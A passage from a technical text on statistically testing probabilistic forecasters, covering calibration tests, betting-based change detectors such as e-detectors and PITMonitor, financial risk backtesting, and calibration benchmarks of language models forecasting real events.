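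The tester must therefore be willing to wait indefinitely and must use more than the forecasts the expert actually made. Tests that use only those forecasts and the outcomes are called prequential, and an ignorant expert can manipulate all of them, even when the data are endless. Olszewski and Sandroni avoid this with a test that also looks at what the theory would have forecast after histories that didn't occur. The test limits the risk of failing an informed expert, and no random choice of theories is likely to pass it on every sequence. This guarantee is modest, because an ignorant expert may still pass on many sequences.

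Another solution is to restrict which theories the test accepts. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) considers theories in which the order of the outcomes doesn't affect their probability, as with tosses of a coin whose bias is unknown. For these theories, there is a prequential test that an informed expert is likely to pass and an ignorant one can't be sure of passing. The test also needs unlimited data, because with a finite record an ignorant expert can still pass, even when limited to these theories.

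Comparing several experts works much faster if one of them is informed. The tester uses each expert's forecasts as the rival probabilities in a bet against the others. Suppose the true probability is always 80% or 20%, an honest expert knows which, and an ignorant one says 50%. The bet against the ignorant expert gains an average of 0.193 in log-wealth per event and reaches 20 times the starting stake after about 16 events. The bet against the honest expert has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching that level. The experts must submit their forecasts at the same time, or the ignorant one could copy the honest one. If nobody is informed, the tester can only learn who is worse.

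A tester could also keep the bets secret by picking a test at random from a list. This helps only if the forecaster doesn't know the list or the average of its tests takes too long to compute. Otherwise, the forecaster can defend against that average, and the chance of failing is again about 5%. For ordinary calibration, limits on computing power give the tester little protection. The minimax theorem shows that a suitable strategy exists without giving a quick way to find it, but Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound*, constructs a forecaster that needs on the order of T^3.5 · ln T steps. Defensive forecasting is even faster and uses a short binary search for each event.

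Accepting a small risk of failing a true expert doesn't help by itself, because the minimax argument gives the ignorant expert the same chance of passing. Giving up on some true experts completely does help. For example, the tester could require the average of p(1 − p) to be at most 0.1, which forces fairly confident forecasts. An honest forecaster of fair coin flips would always fail. But to meet this requirement, an ignorant forecaster of the same flips would have to say about 11% or 89%, and a bettor who knew that the coin was fair would reach a wealth of 20 after about seven flips. The requirement makes sense if the tester only wants experts who can predict the events well.

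### How small an ignorant forecaster can keep the error

The table shows how small a cumulative calibration error an ignorant forecaster can guarantee over T events, and how large an error Nature can force. The last two columns divide these errors by T for a million events and leave out constant factors, so they show only rough sizes.

| Measure | Forecaster can guarantee | Nature can force | Guarantee, in points | Forced, in points |
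|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total error, S_n | 1 | ½ | 0.0001 | 0.00005 |
| Smooth calibration error | order √T | order √T | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| ECE, one group per stated probability | order T^0.663 | order T^0.544 | 0.95 | 0.18 |

Ji and Gu prove a new lower limit for the smooth calibration error, showing that Nature can force an expected error of at least (9/155)√T, or about 5.8 after 10,000 events. Fair coin flips aren't enough for this, because the forecaster can make small corrections that add little to the error. Nature instead makes the event more likely whenever events have exceeded forecasts. For instance, if events have exceeded forecasts by 20 in a stream of 10,000 (S_n = +20), the next event has a probability of 65%. To bring S_n down, the forecaster has to forecast more than 65%, which moves the forecasts away from 50% in a way that shows up in the weighted errors. If S_n reaches √T/3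 in either direction, Nature repeats the same outcome until the end so that the total can't shrink again.

An honest coin forecaster's smooth calibration error is also of order √T. A tester who uses this measure therefore can't separate honest forecasters from ignorant ones by choosing how fast the pass mark shrinks.

For the ECE, the classical strategy restricts the forecasts to m evenly spaced levels. The rounding adds an error of order T/m, and controlling the errors at all levels at once leaves another of order √(mT). The total is smallest, at order T^(2/3), when m is about T^(1/3). With a million events, the forecaster uses 100 levels and has an ECE of around one percentage point. This was the best known rate for more than two decades, until *Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (Dagan, Golowich and colleagues, 2024) reduced the exponent by an unspecified amount.

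Their forecaster repairs old errors much like the informed forecaster in the three-block example. Suppose events have happened more often than forecast at the 30% level. If the next event has a probability of 25%, a forecast of 30% will reduce the surplus on average. Dagan and colleagues turn this into a game on a row of cells, each representing a range of probabilities. One player points to an empty cell, and the other places a plus or minus sign there to mark the direction of a remaining error. Before placing the sign, the second player may erase minus signs to the left of the cell and plus signs to the right, which correspond to errors that the forecaster can now repair. The fewer signs the second player can leave on the board, the smaller the calibration error. The minimax theorem again removes the need to know the true probabilities.

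*Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026) gives a better strategy for this game and the first explicit exponent below ⅔, 0.662942288. The gain has no practical effect yet. If the constant factors were equal, the new limit would be half the old one only after about 10^81 events.

An ECE test can be strict enough to fail ignorant forecasters on some hostile streams, but it may then fail honest forecasters who use many levels. An honest forecaster who spreads a million forecasts evenly over 100 levels has an expected ECE of about 0.31 points from chance alone. If the number of levels grows like T^(1/3), where T is the number of forecasts, the honest forecaster's cumulative error from chance is of order T^(2/3), the same order as the classical guarantee for a forecaster who knows nothing. With ten levels, the honest forecaster's expected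 ECE falls to about 0.1 points, which leaves more room to set a pass mark that an ignorant forecaster can't be sure of meeting.

Dagan and colleagues prove that no forecaster can keep total calibration error below order T^0.544 on every stream. Their proof uses a single distribution of outcomes that doesn't react to the forecasts, so the bound applies even to a forecaster who knows that distribution and reports it honestly. If a tester's pass mark for the ECE shrinks faster than T^(−0.456), honest forecasters will exceed it on average in long records of this kind.

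## Monitoring a deployed forecaster

A forecaster can be honest for years and then stop, because the world changes or because someone alters the data the system receives. The tests in the earlier sections judge the whole record from the first forecast, so a long good record can hide a recent failure. Suppose the coin forecaster has said 50% for a million flips, half of them heads, and the coin then starts landing heads 60% of the time. The normal mixture band with ρ = 300 allows a surplus of about 1,800 heads by then, so the forecaster fails only after about 18,000 more flips. It would have failed after about 520 flips if the coin had been biased from the start.

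Anyone monitoring for such failures has to decide what to test, how often to allow a false alarm, and what to do after an alarm.

A monitor can test calibration, or it can test only whether the relation between forecasts and outcomes has stayed the same. If a forecaster has always said 90% for events with a true probability of 80%, a calibration monitor should raise an alarm and a no-change monitor should not. A no-change monitor suits users who know about a constant bias and correct for it. But it usually assumes that the values it watches are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, and real data often violate this. Calibration tests don't need that assumption and remain valid when outcomes depend on one another.

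### Two limits on false alarms

Under a lifetime limit, the kind used so far, an honest forecaster has at most a 5% chance of ever causing an alarm. The alternative is to set a minimum for the average run length, which is the average number of forecasts before the first false alarm.

A lifetime limit makes late changes slow to detect. While the coin is fair, a bettor who bets that it lands heads 60% of the time loses about 0.02 in log-wealth per flip, so after 10,000 flips only about 10^(−89) of the starting money is left. If the coin then starts landing heads 60% of the time, this bettor needs about 10,300 more flips to reach 20 times the starting money. A new bettor who started at the change would need about 150.

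Nobody knows when the change will come, so the tester has to reserve some money for every possible starting date. With a lifetime limit, all the reserves come out of the same initial unit of money, so the reserve for date τ must shrink, on the whole, faster than 1/τ. A bettor who starts with less has to multiply it more to reach 20. If the change comes ten times later, the bettor's log-wealth has to grow by at least about ln 10, or 2.3, more, which takes about 114 extra flips of the 60% coin.

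Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, prove that the extra delay need not grow faster than this logarithm. In their setting, the distributions before and after the change are both unknown. If the data had followed the new distribution from the beginning, they would count as normal, and the monitor would need at least a 95% probability of never raising an alarm. The observations before a change can by chance look as if they came from the new distribution, and the monitor may then never detect the change. The average delay under a lifetime limit is therefore infinite in this setting, so Saha and Ramdas instead give bounds on the delay that hold with high probability.

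### E-detectors

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, show how to guarantee an average run length by betting. In the basic version, a new bettor with a stake of 1 joins before every forecast, and all the bettors make the same bets. If forecast n multiplies their money by L_n, the total is

M_n = L_n · (M_{n−1} + 1)

While the forecaster is honest, L_n averages at most 1, so the total grows on average by at most the 1 that each newcomer brings. So whenever the tester stops, the expected total is at most the expected number of forecasts so far. A non-negative process with this property is an e-detector. If the monitor raises an alarm when the total reaches A, the total at the alarm is at least A, so the average number of forecasts before a false alarm is also at least A.

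Saha and Ramdas add that the chance of a false alarm within the first m forecasts is at most m/A. With A = 20, the threshold of the earlier tests, an honest forecaster would be guaranteed an average of only 20 forecasts before a false alarm, so e-detectors need much higher thresholds. With A = 10,000, the chance of a false alarm in the first 500 forecasts is at most 5%. If the coin changes to 60%, a bettor who joins at that moment takes about 460 flips to reach 10,000, whether the change comes at flip 1,000 or at flip 10 million. The drawback is that an honest forecaster will eventually cause a false alarm, because an endless stream of flips will eventually contain a long enough run of heads.

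Shin and colleagues also describe a version that uses the richest bettor's money instead of the total. At the same threshold, this version can't raise an alarm earlier than the total would, so they recommend the total unless the tester knows enough about normal data to calculate a lower threshold for the richest bettor's money.

The method was tested on the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team that lost most of its games in 2010–11. The monitor tracked the point difference in each game. It treated an average of −1 or less as normal and was set up to detect an average above 1. If the average stayed normal, the monitor would run for an average of at least 1,000 games, or more than ten seasons, before a false alarm. It raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned to the team. The method assumed that no difference would exceed 80 points, but not that the games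 were independent or had the same distribution.

### PITMonitor

Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, presents PITMonitor, a no-change monitor with a lifetime limit. It works in four steps.

The test first converts each outcome to its PIT value, its position within the forecast distribution. If the forecast for a coin flip is 50% heads, the tester can draw the PIT value at random from between 0 and 0.5 after tails, and from between 0.5 and 1 after heads.

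The monitor then ranks the new PIT value among all the values so far. If it has rank R_t among t values, the monitor computes

p_t = (R_t − 1 + V_t)/t

where V_t is a random number between 0 and 1. If the PIT values are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, every rank is equally likely, and p_t is uniform whatever that distribution is.

The third step is a bet on p_t. The monitor divides the range of p_t into bins, 100 in Farran's experiment, and counts the past values in each, starting each bin at 1. The bet pays the number of bins times the share of counts in the bin where p_t falls. For example, with 100 bins, the bet pays 1.5 if p_t falls in a bin that holds 15 of 1,000 counts.

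Finally, the monitor adds up bets with every possible starting date. The bet that starts at forecast t gets an initial stake of 1/(t(t + 1)), and these stakes sum to 1. With e_t for the payoff of the current bet, the total is

M_t = e_t · (M_{t−1} + 1/(t(t + 1)))

This formula replaces the 1 in the e-detector's formula with a shrinking stake, which turns a minimum average run length into a lifetime limit. The monitor raises an alarm when M_t reaches 20, then estimates when the change occurred by finding the starting point after which the values of p_t look least uniform. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes a software package that uses a similar mixture of restarts to catch late changes.

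Because the stakes shrink, later changes take longer to detect. A bet that starts at forecast 2,500 has an initial stake of 1/(2,500 × 2,501), or about 1 in 6.25 million. To bring the total to 20 alone, it has to multiply that stake by about 125 million. If a fair coin starts landing heads 60% of the time, a bettor who knows this needs about 930 flips to do so, compared with 150 to reach 20 from a stake of 1. The more slowly shrinking stakes that Saha and Ramdas suggest would reduce the required multiple to about 6.6 million. Bets that began shortly before the change also profit from it, so the actual requirement is somewhat lower.

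A late change also causes trouble in the ranking and betting steps. New PIT values join the sample against which the monitor ranks later ones, so the new behaviour gradually comes to look normal. According to a calculation in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026), the ℓ-th value after a change at T gets a p_t that differs from its position among the old values alone by at most ℓ/(T + ℓ). After 100 new values, this limit is 50 percentage points if there were 100 old ones but only 4 if there were 2,500. A long history therefore keeps the change visible in the ranks, but the bettor learns more slowly how to bet on it. If all the new ranks fall in the upper half, a bettor who knew this could double the money at every forecast. With 2,500 old values spread evenly over the bins and 100 new ones, Farran's formula gives an average payoff of only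 1.04 times the money bet.

Farran tested PITMonitor on simulated data, using a neural network trained on 10,000 examples to forecast a number with a normal distribution. The network's forecasts were well calibrated. It then forecast 10,000 streams, each with 2,500 outcomes before a change and 2,500 after. The change was abrupt, took place gradually over 500 forecasts, or began in part of the input range and expanded in steps. Farran compared PITMonitor with seven detectors from a standard software library, all at default settings. The table gives the share of streams with a false alarm before the change, the share with a first alarm after it, and the average delay, counted in forecasts.

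| Monitor | False alarms | Abrupt change | Gradual change | Expanding change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PITMonitor | 3.8% | 96.2%, 77 | 96.2%, 189 | 96.2%, 1,919 |
| ADWIN | 0.9% | 99.1%, 27 | 99.1%, 27 | 99.1%, 115 |
| HDDM_A | 6.0% | 94.0%, 60 | 94.0%, 168 | 52.5%, 2,032 |
| DDM | 9.2% | 90.8%, 405 | 90.0%, 666 | 22.0%, 2,050 |
| HDDM_W | 90.5% | 9.4%, 15 | 9.4%, 46 | 9.4%, 586 |
| EDDM | 91.3% | 8.7%, 344 | 8.7%, 562 | 1.6%, 1,759 |
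| KSWIN | 97% | 2.9%, 16 | 2.8%, 172 | 2.8%, 656 |
| PageHinkley | 99.6% | 0.4%, 1 | 0.4%, 6 | 0.4%, 70 |

PITMonitor's detection and false-alarm rates add up to 100%, so it detected every change that was not preceded by a false alarm. The low detection rates near the bottom of the table are due almost entirely to false alarms. ADWIN did better than PITMonitor on every measure, but its false-alarm rate was only observed over 2,500 forecasts of this kind and is not guaranteed if the stream continues. PITMonitor's 5% limit holds however long the stream runs. The comparison also puts four of the other detectors (DDM, EDDM and the two HDDM versions) at a disadvantage. They need yes-or-no errors as input, and Farran counted a forecast as a failure if its error exceeded the median error in training, so about half of all normal forecasts counted as failures.

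PITMonitor can't detect constant miscalibration. If the coin had landed heads 60% of the time from the first flip, a forecaster who always said 50% would have at most a 5% chance of ever causing an alarm. The monitor can also raise an alarm when calibration improves, though a histogram of the PIT values after the alarm may show whether it improved or worsened. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) reports the same weaknesses in related monitors based on ranks. These monitors missed a harmful shift that was present from the start and didn't separate harmful shifts from harmless ones. When the harmful shift came early in the deployment, they detected it in only a small fraction of runs, although it lowered the model's accuracy by more than 10%. *WATCH* (2025) gives a weighted version of these monitors in which the user can customise the hypothesis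 to test. A tester who cares about calibration itself can run one of the earlier betting tests alongside PITMonitor.

### Ignoring the overall rate

Users may want a monitor to ignore changes they expect. When mortgage rates fall, many borrowers refinance and repay their old loans early. A model's prepayment forecasts will then be too low for almost every loan, but the model may still be right about which loans are more likely to be prepaid. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) separates errors in the overall prepayment rate from errors in ranking the loans.

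The method assumes that the log-odds of prepayment for each loan are

α + β × (the log-odds that the model stated)

If the stated probabilities are right, α is 0 and β is 1. A refinancing wave raises α for all loans. A slope β below 1 means the model exaggerates the differences between loans.

To remove α, the monitor takes the number of prepayments in a month as given and tests only which loans prepaid. Suppose two loans have stated odds of 0.01 and 0.02 and exactly one of them prepays. If the slope is 1, the probability that it was the second loan is two thirds, even if a fall in mortgage rates triples the odds of both. If the slope drops to ½, the probability falls to 59%. The monitor bets on such differences each month.

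Xu applied this to data from Freddie Mac, a US mortgage company, on 1.3 million loans from 1999 to 2025. One model was retrained every January and another stayed frozen. In an initial period the retrained model had a slope of 0.76, and Xu set the lowest acceptable slope at 0.646. A test with a 5% lifetime limit then checked whether the slope had fallen below that value. A second monitor tracked α and allowed values between −0.10 and 0.10, so the true probability behind a stated 1.5% could be anywhere from about 1.36% to 1.66%. A third checked for any change in the slope by starting a new confidence sequence for it every month and raising an alarm when no single value lay in all of them. Its average time to a false alarm is at least 20 months.

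Xu kept the data from January 2016 to August 2025 for a final check. The monitor for α raised an alarm for both models in January 2018, while the test for a slope below 0.646 never did. The change monitor signalled a fall in the frozen model's slope in April 2018. In a supplementary run, it signalled a rise in the retrained model's slope in August 2019, but Xu's slope estimates were slightly lower on average after that date than before it. False alarms are less likely to explain these signals than one would expect from the 20-month guarantee, because in simulations with a constant slope of 0.76, the change monitor raised a false alarm in only 1.6% to 4.1% of runs over 116 months.

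In the earlier data, from 2004 to 2015, the retrained model caused an alarm in January 2005, the month it was first retrained after monitoring began. A planned update can change the relation between forecasts and outcomes just as an unplanned failure can, so a monitor that tests for no change should restart after each update.

Ignoring α makes the monitor slow. In one simulation, the slope fell from 1 to 0.55 over a year. A betting monitor for the slope detected the change in 99% of runs, but with a median delay of 45 months. A conventional monitor of the scores took 16 months, but it also raised an alarm in about 81% of runs in which only α changed. The betting monitor raised no alarms in those runs. Xu had preregistered the goal of halving the best competitor's delay, which the betting monitor did not meet.

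### Banks' risk forecasts

Under the Basel rules, banks forecast their expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst days, and hold capital accordingly. Regulators care only about forecasts that are too low, which leave a bank with too little capital, because forecasts that are too high are merely cautious. In *E-backtesting*, Wang, Wang and Ziegel (2025) test for low forecasts by betting against them.

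For the worst 2.5% of days, the bank reports the loss z that should mark the start of those days, called the value-at-risk, and the expected shortfall r. After a loss of L, the bet pays

(L − z)/(0.025 · (r − z)) if L is above z, and nothing otherwise.

If both forecasts are right, losses exceed z on 2.5% of days, by r − z on average, so the average payoff is 1. For instance, if z is 2% of the portfolio's value and r is 3%, a loss of 4% pays 80 times the stake. The bettor stakes a small share of the money each day, usually less than a tenth. With a stake of 1%, the bettor's money grows by 79% on the day of that loss and shrinks by 1% on any day when the loss doesn't exceed z.

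The bettor uses past payoffs or past losses to decide what share of their money to stake. In the version based on payoffs, the bettor stakes nothing while the average past payoff is below 1, so a long run of cautious forecasts doesn't use up their money. The limit on false alarms depends on the reported value-at-risk, z. If z is too high, the payoff can be too large even when the reported expected shortfall, r, is right, because r − z is then too small. *E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models* (2026) constructs a test that uses only r as the forecast but requires assumptions about how losses develop over time.

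Wang and colleagues use thresholds of 2, 5 and 10, which limit the lifetime chance of a false alarm to 50%, 20% and 10%. Ruodu Wang suggests a matching scale of responses, from no action through monitoring and investigation to rejection of the forecasts. With this scale, even a weak threshold is useful, because a false alarm at 2 leads only to some extra attention. In simulations over 500 trading days, a forecaster who knew the true model reached 2 in 12% of runs and 10 in 0.5%. A forecaster who wrongly assumed normally distributed shocks reached 10 in 88% of runs, after about 250 days on average.

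The researchers also tested forecasts for the NASDAQ Composite index from January 2005 to the end of 2021. The table shows how many trading days the bettor's wealth took to reach each threshold.

| Forecasting method | Average expected shortfall forecast | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal shocks | 2.68% | 540 | 610 | 713 |
| Student-t shocks | 3.00% | 540 | 933 | 1,381 |
| Skewed-t shocks | 3.20% | 540 | 2,639 | 2,889 |
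| Skewed-t shocks, raised by 10% | 3.52% | never | never | never |
| Past losses only | 3.66% | 756 | 862 | 931 |

The forecasts based on normal shocks reached 10 in late 2007, early in the financial crisis. Those based only on past losses were the highest on average but still failed in 2008. The raised skewed-t forecasts were slightly lower on average and never failed. The skewed-t method uses a model of changing volatility, so its forecasts can rise as soon as markets become turbulent, while an average over past losses reacts late.

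This method makes few assumptions, which makes it somewhat slower. In simulations of a sudden change in volatility, it took up to about 30 trading days longer to detect the change than a monitor built on the right kind of model.

### Alarms that never stop

The false-alarm limits of no-change monitors depend on exchangeability. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, Han and Qu (2026) tested one such monitor on real data. They used three large forecasting models that each predict the next 96 values of a series. A filter corrected the forecasts as outcomes arrived, and the monitor tracked the size of the filter's errors. As in PITMonitor, the monitor ranked each new error score among earlier ones and bet that the ranks weren't uniform. When its wealth from these bets reached 20, it raised an alarm that made the filter adapt faster.

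Han and Qu ran three versions of this system on five public data sets, which cover weather, electricity use, road traffic and electricity transformers. If the scores had been exchangeable, they would have expected about 7 of the 135 runs to raise an alarm at the 5% limit. All 135 runs raised alarms, between 18 and 1,340 each. The runs share only five data sets, so they are far from 135 independent pieces of evidence. But when they fed the same monitor artificial exchangeable scores, at most 1 run in 60 raised an alarm, which rules out a simple programming error.

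The scores weren't exchangeable partly because they overlapped. The system made a new 96-step forecast at every step, so two consecutive scores shared 95 of their 96 outcomes. If one score is unusually high, the next will probably be high too, and a bettor can profit from this even though nothing has changed. Han, Li and colleagues (2026) isolated this effect with artificial data in *The Premise Is the Problem*. The bettor's wealth reached 20 in 2 or 3 of 60 runs when every score used fresh random errors, and in 58 or 59 when consecutive scores shared their errors.

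Ville's inequality still holds in these cases, but it only limits the wealth of a bettor whose bets are fair or unfavourable given the past. Every bet on the ranks is fair when the scores are exchangeable, because the next rank is then uniform whatever the earlier ranks were. When scores overlap, the earlier ranks help to predict the next one, so some bets are favourable and the inequality doesn't limit the bettor's wealth. E-detectors rely on the same fair bets, and they also raised alarms in all 135 runs when Han and Qu applied them to the same ranks.

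Using only every 96th forecast removes the overlap. In the artificial data, this restored the guarantee when the monitor was given the true size of the errors. On the real data, it reduced the share of series with an alarm from about 65% to about 4%, but without a guarantee, because real forecast errors can depend on one another for reasons other than overlap. The errors of the original models, without any filter, also caused alarms in 39 of 45 runs or in all 45, depending on how Han and colleagues scaled them. A filter that is still learning can cause false alarms too. In a simulation with independent errors, all 60 runs had an alarm while the filter was learning the normal size of its errors, compared with only 2 when it started with the right value.

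Most of the harm came from the response to the alarms. At one point in the weather data, the filter partly reset its uncertainty estimates after each alarm and then overreacted to a brief disturbance. With one forecasting model, its average squared error rose from 0.36 to about 3. With the other two, the errors grew so large that the researchers stopped all six runs. Removing only the reset prevented most of the harm.

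Automatic correction can also hide a real change from the monitor. When Han and colleagues introduced a lasting change, the filter adapted to it within 96 steps. Over the next 960 steps, an e-detector that monitored the filter's errors raised no alarm in any of 45 runs. When it monitored the unmodified model's errors, it raised an alarm in 28 of those runs and in none of the 45 matching runs without a change. A system that keeps learning should therefore also run an unmodified copy for the monitor to check.

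### A worked specification

Suppose the coin forecaster is a deployed system that forecasts 50% before each flip of ten coins. Each coin is flipped ten times a day, for a total of 100 flips, and each outcome is known before the next forecast.

The operator accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm in the first year, which has 36,500 forecasts. The chance of a false alarm by forecast m is at most m/A, so an e-detector with A = 36,500/0.05 = 730,000 meets this limit. The average time to a false alarm is then at least 20 years.

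**Permitted error.** The operator accepts errors of up to 2 percentage points, so the monitor bets against 52% when checking for too many heads and against 48% when checking for too few. Because the size of a future error is unknown, the monitor uses rival probabilities of 55%, 60% and 70% for too many heads and 45%, 40% and 30% for too few.

The monitor uses eleven groups of flips. One contains every flip, and each of the other ten contains the flips of one coin. Every flip therefore belongs to two groups, each with six bets, so the monitor divides the 1 it adds with each forecast into twelve equal stakes. If the forecaster is within the permitted error, the total over all groups still grows by at most 1 per forecast on average. The monitor raises an alarm when this total reaches 730,000.

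**Restart rule.** After an alarm, the largest account shows which coin or group to examine and whether the forecasts were too high or too low. The operator switches to a fallback forecast and looks for the cause before changing the model, so a false alarm reduces accuracy only temporarily. Once the operator has corrected the forecasts, the monitor resets all its accounts to zero and starts again with the next flip, with the same 5% limit for the following year. It also restarts after every planned update.

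**Expected delay.** A bet that starts at the change has a stake of 1/12, so it has to grow by a factor of 12 × 730,000, or 8.76 million, to reach the alarm threshold of 730,000 alone. The other bets also hold some money, so the alarm can come sooner.

 Shin and colleagues bound the average delay by

ln(8.76 million)/D + V/D² + 1

where D is the average log-growth of the bet per flip after the change and V is the variance of that log-growth. The next table applies this bound to a change that affects all the coins. For comparison, the last two columns use the same bets with a 5% lifetime limit and PITMonitor's shrinking stakes.

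| New share of heads | E-detector, change at any time | Lifetime limit, change after 1 year | Lifetime limit, change after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 9,950 flips (100 days) | 15,800 flips (158 days) | 18,300 flips (183 days) |
| 60% | 1,390 flips (14 days) | 2,200 flips (22 days) | 2,560 flips (26 days) |
| 70% | 270 flips (3 days) | 420 flips (4 days) | 490 flips (5 days) |

If the share of heads rose only to 53%, all the bets would lose money in the long run, and an alarm could take many years even though the error exceeds the permitted 2 points. An operator who needs to catch such errors has to add a rival probability closer to 52% and wait much longer for the evidence. Changes in a single coin also take longer to detect. If one coin changes to 60% and the others stay fair, the bound is still 1,390 flips, but only flips of that coin count, and those take 139 days.

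## Testing language models that forecast real events

People now ask language models how likely a party is to win an election, a central bank to cut interest rates, or a drug trial to finish. Testers can treat the answers like any other probability forecasts, but real events are harder to use for testing than coin flips. A benchmark rarely has more than a few thousand questions, many outcomes are known only months after the forecast, and a single event can decide several questions.

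### How well calibrated the models are

In *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, Fezzi (2026) asked four models for the probability that each of 675 Phase 3 cancer trials would finish. Phase 3 trials are large, late-stage trials that compare a new treatment with existing ones. Of the 675 trials, 509 (75.4%) finished and the rest stopped early.

| Model | Average forecast | ECE | Brier score | Gap in standard deviations |
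|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65.8% | 0.096 | 0.101 | at least 5.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 0.064 | 0.129 | at least 2.3 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 69.4% | 0.083 | 0.130 | at least 3.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 67.3% | 0.219 | 0.223 | at least 4.5 |

The Brier score is the average squared error, so lower is better. A constant forecast of 75.4% would have scored 0.185.

All four models gave forecasts that were too low on average. The last column divides the gap by the largest standard deviation that an honest forecaster with the same average forecast could have. If the trials were independent, a single planned test at the 5% level would reject every model.

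The expected calibration error (ECE) is at least as large as the gap between the average forecast and the overall frequency. The two are equal only if no groups of forecasts err in opposite directions. For Claude both are 0.096, so its forecasts were too low at practically every level. An error like this is easy to correct with Platt scaling, which passes every forecast through the same fitted curve and reduced Claude's ECE to 0.026.

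DeepSeek answered exactly 0 or 100 in 85% of the trials. A single wrong answer of 0 or 100 is enough to reject a model, and DeepSeek gave at least 45. Its squared errors add up to about 150, and the roughly 100 less certain answers can account for only about 100 of that, so the rest must come from wrong answers of 0 or 100.

Part of the gap in the averages may come from the sample. Fezzi used only trials with posted results, which left out every trial withdrawn before enrolling a patient. Forecasts that were honest for all registered trials would have been too low for the trials that remained.

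Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, tested older models on a wider range of topics. They used 1,614 questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus and the prediction market Polymarket that resolved between August 2025 and January 2026. Claude Sonnet 4 had an ECE of 0.104, mostly because it was overconfident, and Platt scaling reduced this to 0.034. With 1,614 forecasts spread evenly over ten groups, an honest forecaster would have an ECE of about 0.026 from chance alone, so chance could account for most of the remaining 0.034.

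The human crowd on Polymarket had a higher ECE (0.055) than the corrected model, but a far better Brier score, 0.061 compared with 0.129. The crowd was much better at telling which events would happen, which calibration doesn't measure. It may also have had later news than the model, because the researchers used prices from the whole time the market was open.

Calibration corrections learned on one set of questions can fail on another. On 3,208 questions from Kalshi, a different prediction market, one such correction, Platt scaling, raised Qwen3-32B's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.097 to 0.148.

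*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models on 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions with no access to news. On the roughly 1,500 later questions, four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192. Always forecasting the overall frequency of "yes" would have scored 0.216. That constant forecast is perfectly calibrated on average, so the models' advantage of about 0.03 comes from distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones.

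### Scoring rules as training rewards

Developers can train language models directly for calibration. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions about news events and tested it on 965 others. They repeated the training with five different rewards, all of them proper scoring rules, so reporting the true probability gives the highest expected reward under each.

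| Reward | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.043 | 0.165 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.045 | 0.168 |
| Spherical | 0.054 | 0.168 |
| Brier | 0.057 | 0.165 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.095 | 0.173 |
| No training | 0.110 | 0.186 |

The scoring rules differ in how much they penalise each kind of error. When an event happens, lowering its forecast from 50% to 1% raises the logarithmic penalty from 0.7 to 4.6, but the Brier penalty only from 0.25 to 0.98. The Beta(8,8) rule concentrates on forecasts near 50% and gives only 0.4% of its weight to those below 20%.

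In training, the model produced eight forecasts for each question, and the method reinforced those that scored better than the group's average. Under Beta(8,8), forecasts of 5% and 15% get almost the same reward, so the model learns little from the difference. Only about 28% of the events happened, so many good forecasts would have been low, which may explain why this reward improved calibration least.

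The smaller differences in the table are weak evidence. With about 1,000 forecasts in ten groups, an honest forecaster's ECE has a standard deviation of about 0.008, so the 0.013 gap between the logarithmic and Brier rewards could be due to chance. The main comparison also used only one training run per reward. Each model answered every question five times, but the five answers share one outcome, so they don't make the sample five times larger.

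### What a few hundred questions can show

Suppose a model always says 70% and the true rate is 75.4%, as in the cancer trials. A bettor who knows the true rate adds an average of 0.0072 to log-wealth per question and reaches 20 times the starting money after about 415 independent questions. A bettor who must learn the rate by Laplace's rule needs about 875 questions, more than Fezzi's whole sample. A single planned test has a 50% chance of rejecting the model after about 280 questions and an 80% chance after about 550.

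The next table shows how large a constant error must be for a test to have about an even chance of detecting it. It assumes forecasts of 50%, independent questions and a 5% risk of a false alarm.

| Questions | Where this size occurs | One planned test | Betting test that learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 136 | Fezzi, recent trials | 8.4 points | 13.9 points |
| 350 | Foresight Arena, planned | 5.2 points | 9.0 points |
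| 675 | Fezzi, main sample | 3.8 points | 6.7 points |
| 965 | Turtel and colleagues | 3.2 points | 5.7 points |
| 1,614 | Dai and colleagues | 2.4 points | 4.5 points |

Current benchmarks can reveal errors of five or ten percentage points, but not errors of one or two. Overconfidence is harder to detect than a constant error because the tester has to divide the questions into groups.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, made a similar calculation for a live benchmark in which AI agents compete with Polymarket prices. Each agent commits to its forecasts before a deadline and reveals them later, so it can't copy its rivals. The agent's edge is the market's Brier score minus its own. To have an 80% chance of detecting an edge in a single planned test, the benchmark needs about

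6.2 × 4q(1 − q) × d² / edge²

independent questions, where q is the true probability and d is the typical distance between the agent's forecast and the market price. With q at 50% and d at 15 points, an edge of 0.02 takes 348 questions and an edge of 0.01 takes 1,392.

Keeping d at 15 points overstates how many questions it takes to detect a small edge when the agent is honest. If the agent's forecasts are the true probabilities, its expected edge is the average of d². An edge of 0.01 then means the agent is typically 10 points from the market, and the formula gives about 620 questions.

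The benchmark is planned as 50 rounds of seven questions. The paper's leaderboard comes from a simulation of that plan, so it doesn't measure any real model. The best simulated agent had an edge of 0.0049 with a standard error of 0.0036, which is too small to distinguish from luck.

### Questions that share a cause

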